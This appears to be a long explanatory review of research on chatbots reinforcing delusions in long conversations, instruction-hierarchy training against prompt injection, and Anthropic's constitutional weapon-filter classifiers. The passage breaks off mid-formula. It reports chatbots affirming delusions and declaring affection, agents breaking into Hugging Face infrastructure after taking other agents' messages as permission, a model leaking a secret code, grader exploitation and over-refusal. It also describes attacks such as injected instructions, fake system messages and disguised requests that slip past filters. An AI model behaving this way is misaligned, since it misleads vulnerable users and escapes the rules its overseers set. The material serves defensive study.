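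The transcripts are strong evidence that chatbots reinforced users' delusions. Brooks asked whether his belief was true, and the chatbot repeatedly told him it was. But showing that chatbots cause illness would require following many users over time and comparing them with similar people who use chatbots less.

In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency involving psychosis or mania. That is about 560,000 people, based on the 800 million weekly users that Santa Clara University cites. But any group of 800 million includes many people who would have such symptoms without a chatbot, so the estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT contributes to them.

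### Newer models in the same conversations

Most of the logs in the March study came from GPT-4o. To test whether later models would have done better, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, took 589 excerpts from 18 of the participants' logs, most of them close to 20 messages long. At each user message, they gave a newer model the real conversation up to that point and asked for a reply. A model judge scored the reply, and the researchers then discarded it and moved on to the next real message. The tested model therefore always continued from the original chatbot's replies rather than its own.

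The scored categories included delusional content, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming sentience, and relational content, such as declaring affection.

| Model | Delusional | Relational |
|---|---|---|
| Original replies in the logs | 86.2% | 67.0% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 36.0% |
| Grok 4.20, reasoning off | 70.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 7.1% |

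The second row is the right baseline. GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies, yet its rate fell by more than a third when it ran again. The researchers had chosen excerpts in which the original chatbot behaved badly, partly by chance, so any model would look better on a second try. GPT-5.4's rate is about 35 points lower than GPT-4o's in the rerun, and 71 points lower than that of the original replies.

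A model that does well in one category can do badly in another. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, produced almost as little delusional content as GPT-5.4 mini, but it discouraged harm in only 5.0% of relevant replies, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. Newer and larger models were not always better. Among Anthropic's models, relational content was 13.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 27.0% for the larger Opus 4.7.

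Gemini 2.5 Pro produced delusional content in 64.1% of its replies, so Gemini may have helped Brooks recover because it responded to his claims without weeks of shared history. A fresh chat with ChatGPT might have done the same.

Moore and colleagues also tested the effect of history by adding earlier messages from the same conversation. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, models failed to discourage self-harm 30.0% of the time, and adding 350 messages raised this to 41.1%. Each extra 100 messages raised delusional content by about 4 points and relational content by about 6, even after the researchers accounted for how often the original chatbot had already behaved that way.

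The added messages also contained more of the user's delusional statements, which the analysis did not adjust for. This may explain why the result seems to conflict with Johnson and Huo's finding that length had no detectable effect once they accounted for what a conversation contained. Adding 350 messages about an unrelated topic, such as gardening, would be a better test of length alone.

Context affects models differently. 404 Media described tests with a simulated delusional user in which the safer models, Claude and the newest GPT, became more cautious as the chat went on. Tests that use a fixed transcript can't show such a model changing the course of a conversation, because the user's next message stays the same whatever the model says. Simulated users, however, may not behave like people in distress.

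Researchers usually test models through an API, while the public uses an app with its own system prompt and memory, so results from one may not hold for the other. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) therefore ran 56 conversations of 20 turns with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, using both the API and the app.

### Reminding a model of reality

If a model goes along with a delusion partly because of what has accumulated in the conversation, one remedy is to interrupt that build-up. Liu, Zheng and colleagues tried this in a small study for ICML 2026, *A Prompt-Masked Pilot for History-Dependent Safety Degradation in Multi-Turn Conversational Agents*. They created nine simulated users and ran each through three 12-turn conversations. The model received periodic grounding (repeated prompts to bring it back to reality) in one, a single instruction to adopt a safety-minded persona in another, and neither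 in the third.

Two model judges scored each of the 27 conversations from −1 to 4 for how far the chatbot confirmed the user's unsupported belief. Grounding lowered the average score by 0.55 points compared with no intervention (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.73).

The significance test compares two conversations for each of nine users. If grounding had no effect, each user's difference between the two conversations would be equally likely to be positive or negative. Nine differences can take 2⁹ = 512 patterns of signs. The reported p-value of 0.0078 equals 4/512, so only four of those patterns would give a difference as large as the one observed. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation for these nine users, but they are invented, and the test doesn't measure how well they represent real ones.

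The researchers found no difference between grounding and the single instruction (0.03 points, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.18). Twelve turns may be too short for a difference to appear. In the role-play study, characters assigned once in the system prompt faded over a hundred rounds, and a safety persona might fade too.

They also removed the intervention prompts before judging, so that the judges would not know which condition each conversation came from. But a simple classifier correctly identified the condition from the chatbot's wording in 15 of 27 cases, compared with 9 expected by chance. The judges may therefore have been rewarding a careful tone as well as better answers.

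Results from a November 2026 test were less hopeful for brief corrections. Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, had simulated users put delusional claims to Claude Haiku 5.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and a Qwen model. In some runs, Luthra told the model to be honest at turn 4. In others, Luthra asked the model to assess its own conduct, or told it that its replies had made the user more confident. The models clearly criticised the user's claims after each intervention, but went back to affirming them within a few turns once the simulated user returned to the subject.

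When Luthra presented the same claims outside the conversation, the models criticised them correctly, so lack of knowledge does not explain the failure. Similarly, in SPINE, models that gave in to a stubborn user often still had the correct position in their written reasoning. Neither claiming seniority nor removing the emotional content had a clear effect, although Luthra tested each on one model with a small sample.

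Luthra suspects that the models' earlier affirmations outweigh a short correction, but did not test this. It could be tested by keeping the user's messages and replacing the models' earlier replies with neutral ones. If the corrections then lasted, the original replies were the reason they had not lasted before.

The two experiments are compatible. Luthra's corrections came after the model had begun to agree, whereas a safety persona given at the start could prevent the first agreement. Repeated grounding might also work where a single correction fails. But one study used nine simulated users and the other tested most of its interventions on one model, so both are more useful for choosing what to test next than for deciding what a company should deploy.

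### What OpenAI changed

In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions. Later that month, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a crisis line when a user first mentions suicide, but give an unsafe answer many messages later.

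The same post described a weakness closer to Brooks's case. If a user who has not slept for two nights says they are invincible, ChatGPT might explore the idea with curiosity and so reinforce it. OpenAI planned an update so that ChatGPT would explain the danger of sleep deprivation and recommend rest.

In September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models. Later evidence that this helps is weak. In *DelusionEval*, high reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's delusional content by 2.6 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. Reasoning had eliminated the wrong answers on logic puzzles in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, but a delusional conversation may not contain clues the model can recheck, as a puzzle does.

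OpenAI published its main results in October 2025, after working with more than 170 clinicians to update GPT-5. To measure the change, OpenAI used an automated grader to score how often replies to difficult test conversations met its guidelines, and clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated how far substandard replies had fallen in real use, compared with the August version of GPT-5.

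| Subject | Met guidelines, August GPT-5 | Met guidelines, October GPT-5 | Fall in undesired replies, clinicians | Fall in substandard replies, real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% | about 80% |

The improvement looks much larger on the automated test than on the other two measures. On that test, the failure rate for psychosis and mania fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of 89%. The 39% drop that clinicians found is not directly comparable because they used a different baseline, but their judgement is the most independent of the three measures. One weakness of the automated test is that OpenAI used the same guidelines to teach the model and to grade it. Clinicians agreed with each other on only 71–77% of ratings.

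OpenAI also reported more than 95% reliability in long conversations, the setting it had worried about in August. That test covered requests for self-harm instructions. A model can refuse such requests throughout a long conversation and still reinforce a user's delusions late in it, for example by telling him that he has discovered a new physics.

More recently, OpenAI has given ChatGPT "safety summaries", notes on earlier safety-related context to help it recognise a risk that builds up gradually. On GPT-5.5 Instant, safe responses improved by 52% in cases involving harm to others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These figures do not cover delusions either. Users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary replies with and without the summaries.

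When discussing the October figures, Santa Clara University noted Adler's warning that companies are more inclined to publish results that reflect well on them. Outside tests support part of OpenAI's claim, since GPT-5.4 did far better than GPT-4o on the real logs, but GPT-5.4 still got worse with more context.

Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, said that chatbots in long conversations can struggle to recognise that what they are saying has become absurd and to correct course. Longreads (2025) reported that Anthropic was working on discouraging delusional spirals. Activation capping is a more experimental approach. It made Qwen more cautious when researchers replayed a simulated delusional conversation.

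### What the remedies cost

A reminder to take a break is easy to add, but it only helps if the user acts on it. It also leaves the chat history in place, so a user who comes back to the same chat after a break returns to the same story. Adler therefore suggests encouraging users to start a new chat. This fits Luthra's finding that models criticise a claim when given it without the earlier conversation. Unlike Microsoft's cap on Bing, a suggestion would not cut off harmless long conversations.

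A determined user can carry the story into a new chat. One participant in the March study asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted that message into many later conversations. Product features that retain information from earlier chats could unintentionally have the same effect.

Grounding carries a different risk. A chatbot that has been affectionate for weeks and suddenly turns clinical may hurt someone who has few other people to talk to. Several participants also feared that the company would erase "their" conscious chatbot, and Moore and colleagues thought these fears fed delusions about AI developers. A user with such fears could take a sudden change of tone as confirmation of them. OpenAI tried to avoid this in the sample reply it published in October, which tells a frightened user plainly that no aircraft can steal thoughts, but takes the fear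 seriously and suggests people to contact. Nobody has yet shown that this approach works better than a colder one over a long conversation.

The March study recommends the stricter rule that general-purpose chatbots should never claim sentience or express romantic or platonic attachment. This would remove two of the most common themes in the logs. It would also limit fiction and companionship for people who know they are talking to a chatbot.

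Distress is hard to detect automatically because it is rare. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, which is 700 in a million. A detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 630 of those 700 users and about 10,000 others, so roughly 94% of its alarms would be false. Even in the March study, where every participant had shown signs of delusion, 51 of the 133 messages flagged for violent thoughts did not express any, partly because of role-play.

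Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lost in Delusion* that earlier safety research mostly tested general therapeutic quality or whether a model could detect a crisis in a single turn. A chatbot could do well on such tests and still miss distress connected to a delusion.

The harm from a false alarm depends on how the system responds. If the chatbot becomes a little more careful, the user may not notice. An error in a safety summary is more harmful because it can affect later replies. OpenAI's summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Having a stranger read the conversation or notifying a friend is a serious intrusion, and people who expect it may stop confiding in the chatbot. OpenAI sends conversations about planned harm to others to human reviewers, who can involve the police in urgent cases. As of August 2025, it did not refer self-harm cases to the police,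 citing privacy.

Privacy is less of an obstacle when the user asks for help. Brooks wanted someone at OpenAI to read his conversation and offered to send it. In such cases, Adler advises giving the chatbot an accurate list of its own features, testing whether it describes them honestly, and staffing the support team well enough to answer.

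## Training models to rank instructions by source

A company can tell its chatbot to stay grounded in reality, but the model reads that instruction alongside everything the user has written and may follow the user instead. Instruction-hierarchy training teaches a model which source to obey when instructions conflict. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to Wallace and colleagues, who in 2024 proposed ranking system messages above user messages, and user messages above the output of tools such as search engines. OpenAI has since split the system prompt into a system message, which comes from the model's provider, and a developer message, which comes from whoever builds a product on the model. The order of priority is now system, developer, user, tool.

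### How the ranking settles a conflict

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) uses the example of a maths tutor. The developer tells the model to help without giving away the answer. A student asks for only the answer to x² + 2x + 1 = 0. Replying "x = −1" would put the student's instruction above the developer's. The model should instead rewrite the equation as (x + 1)(x + 1) = 0 and ask which value of x makes this zero.

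Guo and colleagues express the rule as a shrinking set of allowed replies. Let B be the replies still allowed and C the replies that satisfy the next source's instructions. The rule starts with every possible reply and works down the order:

B ← B ∩ C if the two sets share any reply; otherwise B stays the same

Suppose the tutor's system message bans swearing, the developer's instruction is to withhold the answer, and the student demands the answer. The only replies allowed are those that don't swear and don't give the answer. None of these meets the student's demand, so the model ignores it. If the student had asked for help in French instead, some of the allowed replies would be in French, and the model should choose one of those.

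The formula treats all of one source's instructions as a single set, so if a student asks for both French and the answer, it would drop the harmless request for French along with the forbidden request for the answer. *Hierarchical Alignment* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting messages into separate instructions and giving each a weight. A program then finds the set of compatible instructions with the largest total weight. If system instructions weigh 100, user instructions 10 and tool output 1, the program keeps the system instruction to withhold the answer (100) over the student's request for it (10). It also keeps the request for French (10), which conflicts with no other instruction. The gaps between the weights have to be large, because even with these weights, eleven user instructions that all contradicted one system instruction would outweigh it by 110 to 100.

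Tool output causes another difficulty. If a web page contains an instruction to end the reply with an advert, that instruction conflicts with no higher-ranked one, so the formula would allow it. OpenAI wants models to ignore malicious instructions in tool output, which means treating the page as information rather than instructions.

Whether a model should treat a message as information or as a request depends on what the user has asked for. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (Kariyappa and Suh, 2026) describes a system message that forbids sharing project details outside the company, and an outsider's email asking when the next model will come out. If the user wants a summary of the inbox, the model only has to report the email, but if the user wants the emails answered, the email becomes a request that conflicts with the system message.

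### Grading obedience with code

Reinforcement learning looks well suited to teaching a model to rank instructions by source. The model answers conversations with conflicting instructions, a grader scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI found three problems with doing this naively. A model may understand the ranking but still break a rule because the task was too hard. Many conflicts are matters of opinion, so another model has to grade the answers, and the model in training can learn to exploit the grader's mistakes. The model can also score well by refusing too much. If every training example about a password rewards keeping it secret, the easiest strategy is to refuse whenever a password comes up.

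IH-Challenge, an OpenAI training dataset, uses tasks simple enough for a short Python program to grade. A higher-ranked message sets a rule, such as including the word "kiwi" or never revealing a PIN, and a lower-ranked message is designed to make the model break it. The program only checks for the word or the PIN, so it works whatever the lower-ranked message contains. Guo and colleagues left out jailbreak requests because code cannot reliably determine whether an answer is harmful.

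A language model wrote the tasks, their grading programs and sample answers that should pass or fail. The researchers discarded tasks whose programs graded the samples wrongly, then reviewed the rest by hand. Some tasks combine up to six rules, and others ask the model to pick out one item, such as the last city mentioned. Other tasks penalise refusal. In one, the higher-ranked message gives a password and says it is not confidential, so a model that withholds it fails.

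A fixed set of attacks would soon become too easy, so another model writes new ones during training. It drafts a lower-ranked message, tests whether the model in training breaks the rule, and revises the message within a limited number of tries. The model in training then gives several answers to the final version and learns from their scores. The attacking model never changes, but its messages get harder because it revises them against a model that keeps improving.

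### What the training changed

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 mini to rank instructions by source, and its average score on 16 robustness tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The "+10.0%" in the paper's abstract is a gain in percentage points, and the relative gain is about 12%. The failure rate fell by nearly two thirds, from 15.9% to 5.9%.

In multi-turn conversations that human red-teamers had written against earlier models, the trained model sided with the developer over the user 95% of the time, up from 83%. But when system and developer messages conflicted, the score stayed at 86%.

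The most important results come from tests that don't resemble the training tasks. Some of these tests use prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a tool returns. The score on OpenAI's own injection test rose from 44% to 100%, but the score on a public one, CyberSecEval 2, rose only from 88% to 91%. The researchers also tested the model on difficult conversations like those ChatGPT receives, with a written safety policy in the system message. Training on tasks about kiwis and PINs had made the model better at following this policy, and unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%.

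For a harder test, the researchers hired 127 people to attack the models. The testers could adapt after every attempt, and they shared a bounty, usually $510, for each combination of model and task type that they broke.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Tasks broken | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 32.8 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52.4 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a monitor checking replies | 43.1 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

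The testers tried harder against the trained model and succeeded less. But they worked on the same 19 types of task that the model had trained on, so the result doesn't show how well the model would resist a poem asking for weapons advice. The researchers also trained an attacking model against the finished one, and the attacker's success rate kept rising, though the monitor slowed the rise.

### The price in refusals

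Guo and colleagues repeated the training without the tasks that penalise refusal. The scores in this table are averages over several tests, and higher is better in every column.

| Training tasks | Resists conflicting instructions | Avoids over-refusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 94.1% | 95.0% | 95.7% | 77.3% |
| Without the anti-refusal group | 95.7% | 83.1% | 97.4% | 61.3% |

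The second model scored better on attacks and safety, but partly by refusing harmless requests, and its helpfulness fell by 16 points.

With all four groups, the trained model's score on IH-Challenge's own over-refusal test rose from 79% to 100%, but it had been trained on very similar tasks. On a test adapted from the older TensorTrust benchmark, the score fell from 91% to 90%. The trained model also did somewhat worse in ordinary use. Its replies beat those of OpenAI's older o1 model 66% of the time, down from 71%, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI's announcement lists both declines under the heading "No capability regressions", whereas the paper calls them slight regressions.

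### Two goals that cannot both win

Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*, separate a task into its goal and its constraints. In a request to summarise a paper in exactly three bullets, the summary is the goal and the three bullets are a constraint. The researchers found that IH-Challenge and a similar dataset from the chip company NVIDIA contain conflicts between two constraints, or between a constraint and a goal, but none between two goals.

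Their October 2026 study fills the gap with 9,544 examples, each containing two instructions that tell the model to change each other's text. In one example, the system message asks the model to put the user's message inside a pair of tags, while the user asks it to swap capital and small letters in the system message. The right answer is the user's message, unchanged, between the tags. Code carries out both instructions to produce the right and wrong answers, and training teaches the model to prefer the right one. The exercise makes the model treat a lower-ranked instruction as text to work on instead of an order, though hardly anyone would use a chatbot this way.

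The main measure is the conflict resistance rate:

conflict resistance rate = performance under conflict ÷ performance without it

In Yang and colleagues' results, for example, Qwen3-4B scored 88.4 on following formatting rules when nothing contradicted them and 33.5 when the user contradicted them, so its rate was 33.5/88.4, or about 38%. Dividing by the first score avoids penalising a model for rules it can't follow even without a conflict.

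Training on the new examples raised the average rate by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 points for Gemma 4 12B. The rate rose in all ten categories tested, which cover more realistic conflicts than the training did. One of the four benchmarks, from *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), varies the languages of the conflicting instructions. In another, a software project's description file contained an instruction to run an installation command. Qwen tried to run the command before training, but afterwards it summarised the project and asked the user first.

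The rate is a ratio, so it can also rise when performance without conflict falls. One of Yang and colleagues' training methods raised Llama 3.1 8B's rate from 17% to 85% in single-turn tests, mostly by lowering its performance without conflict from 79.6 to 27.0. This doesn't explain Chen and colleagues' gains, since average performance on tasks without conflict changed by only +1.7 and −1.1 points. In a few cases the rate exceeded 100%, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one. They regard this as over-defence and suggest adding examples without conflicts to the training.

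Adding the new examples to part of NVIDIA's dataset raised the rates by 18.0 and 10.5 points compared with using that part alone. Some of this gain may come from having more data, since the combined set was two and a half times as large. The models handle fixed conflicts better, but the study didn't test adaptive attacks, so nobody knows how they would do against testers like OpenAI's.

### Rank, position and prestige

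In *Control Illusion*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether six older models respected message roles at all by giving them conflicting instructions. For example, the system message might ask for at least ten sentences and the user for fewer than five. Averaged over several ways of presenting the conflict, the models obeyed the system message in only 9.6% to 45.8% of replies, although they usually followed either instruction when it was given alone.

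For three of the models, Geng and colleagues also put both demands in one user message and attributed them to sources of different social standing: a chief executive and an intern, a paper in *Nature* and a personal blog, or 90% of experts and a minority. The table shows how often the model followed the demand from the higher-ranked source, among replies that satisfied exactly one of the two.

| Model | System over user | Chief executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
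|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

In Geng and colleagues' tests, only consensus clearly influenced all three models, which is narrower than their conclusion that social standing influences models more than message roles do. They gave each demand the higher standing equally often, so a model that ignored standing should score about 50%. Qwen's 54.0% for the chief executive is close to that, and two of Claude's scores are well below it. Popularity was also the strongest of the thirteen pressures in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, though it added little there. The low scores in the first column mean that the models preferred the user's message, which also came last.

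In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested whether models favour an instruction because of its role or its position. They moved instructions around without changing the wording, and collected nearly 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models, some run both with and without reasoning. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first one 72% to 95% of the time, compared with 23% to 63% when the instructions were in separate messages.

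A system instruction normally comes first and in its own message, and instructions in that position often lose to later ones that conflict with them. In every Qwen model, they lost most of these conflicts. In the two open-weight gpt-oss models, which OpenAI trained to follow the hierarchy, the system instruction won 63% and 76% of conflicts, excluding replies that followed neither instruction. Counting all usable replies, it won 35% and 51%.

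When the task was to call a tool or write a file, models followed an instruction less reliably if it was in the system message than if the same words were in an opening user message labelled as the operator's. The gap ranged from 6 to 49 points. The system message also contains descriptions of the available tools, which may explain the result. On other kinds of task, the gpt-oss models followed instructions more reliably when they were in the system message. Replies rarely disclosed that an instruction had been dropped, and at most 2.9% mentioned the conflict or hedged.

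Newer commercial models do much better. *IH-BENCHMARK* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026), by researchers at the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested 32 model configurations and found overall compliance between 32.9% and 97.8%, with GPT-5.4 scoring highest. On average, models upheld system instructions against users in 84.6% of cases and users' instructions against tool output in 69.6%. Models that do well on one don't always do well on the other. Grok 4.20, for example, scored 92.7% against users and 61.2% against tools.

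McCauley and colleagues found that adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override a rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. Models were good at keeping to permitted topics and opinions (93.8%) but poor at obeying a ban on all tool use (53.2%). Each test had only one user message, so these results don't cover conversations in which the rule is far back in the history.

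### Harmless turns before the conflict

Kariyappa and Suh tested the effect of distance by putting zero, four or eight harmless exchanges between a system instruction and a user message that contradicted it. Three reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, generally broke the instruction more often as the number of exchanges increased, especially when the instruction concerned formatting.

They also read the models' written reasoning to see where each failure began. A model could overlook the system instruction, rank the two instructions wrongly, or reach the right decision and then not carry it out. On formatting rules, the Gemma and Qwen models overlooked the instruction more often as the conversation grew. When Claude failed safety tests, it had mostly reached the right decision but not carried it out. In one such failure, the model noted in its reasoning that a secret code must not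 appear in the reply, then translated the system message into pseudocode that included the secret code.

The sharpest decline came in a small artificial test of Gemma 4 31B. The system message told the model to answer only in English, and the user later asked for French. The model kept to English 61.7% of the time after one harmless exchange, but never after eight. It still almost always answered correctly when asked directly whether the user's message conflicted with the system message. Kariyappa and Suh used this ability by having a model check the conversation for conflicts or review its own draft. The best version cut violations by 81% to 99% across three models. On GPT-5.3, the reduction was 86% for fixed attacks but only 45% for adaptive ones.

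Some of the decline is unrelated to rank. *SEQUOR* (2026) tested instructions that users gave for the rest of a conversation and found that models followed them less and less over time, even though nobody contradicted the instructions. When the user replaced an instruction, accuracy rose sharply and then fell again. A new instruction may therefore work better than an older one of higher rank, which would help explain why repeated grounding looked promising for delusional conversations.

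A model's own earlier replies can also make it less likely to follow the system message. Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *IHDec*, used conversations in which the user had already contradicted the system message once. When they replaced the model's earlier reply with a neutral sentence, the model followed the system message more often at the next turn. It did so more often still when they used a reply written without the user's conflicting demand. Refusals and acceptances in the history had a similar effect on cybersecurity questions. Yang and colleagues found that models followed the system message less often when a conflict was repeated over two turns than when it appeared only in the first. In the repeated case, most models without special training followed it less than 15% of the time.

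Liu and colleagues try to keep the user's messages from outweighing the system message while the model is writing. Their method compares the model's next-token predictions with and without each source's messages. If removing the user's messages changes the prediction more than removing the system message does, the method shifts the prediction towards the system message. In multi-turn conflicts, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 31.2% to 50.7% but roughly doubled the time it took to reply.

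The paper presents the method as a fix for hierarchy training that breaks down over several turns, but its own results are mixed. One trained model's score fell from 26.8% in single-turn conflicts to 12.6% in multi-turn ones, while the score of another, trained with reinforcement learning, rose from 47.6% to 51.7%.

### Stories that contradict no instruction

Ranking instructions by source only helps when they conflict. Suppose the developer of a storytelling app asks for vivid adventures, and a user spends forty turns on one in which the chatbot becomes conscious and needs rescuing. Every message fits the developer's instruction, so if the user starts to believe the story, the ranking gives the model no reason to stop. It wouldn't have helped Allan Brooks either, because he wasn't trying to override any instructions when he asked whether his formula was real.

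Kariyappa and Suh define conflict more broadly, to include breaking an implied requirement to stay within what higher-ranked sources have authorised. On this definition, a customer-service bot that drifts into a romance breaks that requirement even if the developer never wrote a rule against it. But the model has to work out what the developer would have wanted, and a Python program can't check whether the model is right.

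General written principles can cover some cases that a developer didn't foresee. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, sets out a chain of command. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, this chain includes the Spec itself and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. The Spec's stated goals include preventing serious harm and making models useful to the people who build on them and use them. OpenAI acknowledges that its goals can conflict and that its released models don't yet fully match the document. It also doesn't want a model to pursue the company's mission of benefiting humanity on its own initiative, so a model in an unforeseen situation is meant to interpret the Spec's principles rather than act on its own idea of the greater good.

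Some rules need more interpretation than others when a request is fictional. A ban on poison recipes also covers a working recipe in a villain's monologue. A rule requiring accurate answers is harder to apply, because a tutor can still join in a story but has to notice when the user has left it and needs a fact, as with the homework question about the moons of Mars.

Under this scheme, an instruction to adopt a persona has the rank of whoever gave it. A developer's instruction to play a character therefore outranks a user's request to drop it. If a user invents a character who is free of all rules, a model that has learned the hierarchy well should adopt the character's manner but stay within the developer's limits.

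Software labels each message with its source, so a user who types "I am the developer" is still a user. In one test, Guo and colleagues used fake system messages that gave authority to the attacker, and the trained model resisted them much better than the original did. AI agents can also wrongly accept authority from each other. Chen and colleagues cite an incident in which OpenAI agents, while taking a test, broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some of the agents had treated messages from other agents as permission to override their security rules.

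The ranking is less useful when a user's claim doesn't conflict with a higher-ranked instruction. For example, a user might say they are a nurse and ask what dose of a common drug is dangerous. If the developer has written that all users are hospital staff, a higher-ranked source supports the claim. Without such a statement, the model has to weigh how plausible the claim is against the harm if it is false, because an honest nurse and a liar would have the same rank.

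A developer who foresees a problem can write a rule that makes the conflict explicit, as Guo and colleagues did with their safety policy. Rules about manner seem harder to enforce. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited a "reflection agent", a chatbot that people used in a randomised trial, against its system prompt. Despite an instruction not to be overly agreeable, the agent validated participants in 51.7% of its turns. It also restated or summarised what they had said in 84% of turns, although it was told to summarise only occasionally. An instruction to challenge participants made no difference, whereas reply length and advice-giving did change with the instructions. An earlier version with a milder caution against agreeableness validated people in 84% of turns, so firmer wording may have helped, but the two versions also had different participants.

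Rules telling a model not to flatter and to question extraordinary claims might have protected Brooks. IH-Challenge can't train these rules directly because code can't grade them, so any protection depends on training on simpler rules carrying over. OpenAI's safety results show that some of it does. However, those results concern categories of forbidden content, and it is usually easier to tell whether a reply contains forbidden content than whether encouragement has become flattery.

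## Filters that read the whole exchange

Alongside the chatbot, a developer can run a classifier, a separate program that scores text for how likely it is to be harmful, and stop the reply when the score gets too high. A story or persona that changes the chatbot's behaviour may not affect the classifier, because the classifier has only one task. Anthropic has published detailed tests of its Constitutional Classifiers, filters of this kind that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

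### From written rules to a trained filter

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, began with a "constitution" of rules in ordinary language about what the model may and may not help with. For example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making Schedule 1 chemicals, the most tightly controlled class under the international ban on chemical weapons. A language model used the rules to write training examples, both allowed and forbidden. The researchers also varied the examples automatically and added large numbers of harmless messages and replies, to reduce false alarms. Willison (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, quotes the paper's point that developers can adapt to a new threat by changing the rules, generating new examples and retraining.

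Two filters were trained on the examples. The input filter reads the user's message, and the output filter reads the reply as the model writes it, so it can stop a reply partway through. The output filter catches many attacks that get past the model's own training, including many-shot jailbreaking, and the input filter catches attempts to get around the output filter.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the filters cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. They also added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and 0.38 percentage points to its refusal rate. Participants in a bounty programme found one universal jailbreak.

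These results come from more than one version of the system. Anthropic's original announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that a prototype withstood thousands of hours of human red-teaming but refused too many harmless requests. The version with the small increase in refusals did about as well as the prototype on synthetic tests, which are easier to withstand than attacks by a determined person.

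### Judging the request and reply together

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, January 2026) described new weaknesses in the two-filter design and a replacement for it. Each filter checked only one side of the conversation, so a request and a reply in disguised or metaphorical language could each look harmless even though together they revealed something dangerous.

Disguising a request to get it past a filter can make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74.2% of questions right on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, but its accuracy fell to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. An attacker may get past the filter and receive poor instructions. But the large gap between the two attacks suggests that others could reduce accuracy less, so developers can't rely on worse answers for protection.

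The replacement is an exchange classifier, a filter that evaluates a model's reply together with the input that produced it. It first reads the user's message alone, as an input filter would. As the model replies, it reads the new tokens in small batches and evaluates them along with everything that came before. If the user has said that "flour" stands for something else, only a filter that sees both messages can detect what a reply about flour means.

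For the first version, the researchers fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5 as an ordinary input filter, then used it on exchanges without training it specifically for them. This filter cost 50% more to run than the old pair of filters, mainly because the old output filter was a smaller model.

### A cheap first check

Nearly all conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large filter on every one wastes computation. Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which a small classifier reads every exchange and passes anything suspicious to a larger, more accurate one. The larger classifier decides whether to block the exchange. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but doesn't interrupt the user, so the small classifier can flag many more exchanges than a filter that refuses requests directly.

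In the first cascade, the small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the large one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If checking one exchange with the large classifier costs 1 unit, the average cost of the cascade is

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.43

The first stage accounts for 0.33 of this 0.43, or about 77%, the same share the researchers report. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier, although a newer large classifier alone reduced compute threefold. Most of the remaining compute went to the small classifier, so the next step was to replace it with something that needed less.

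### A probe for harmful exchanges

The replacement was a linear probe, which adds almost no cost because it reads activations that the model has already computed. It estimates the probability that an exchange is harmful:

zₜ = W·ψₜ + b

pₜ = σ(zₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−zₜ))

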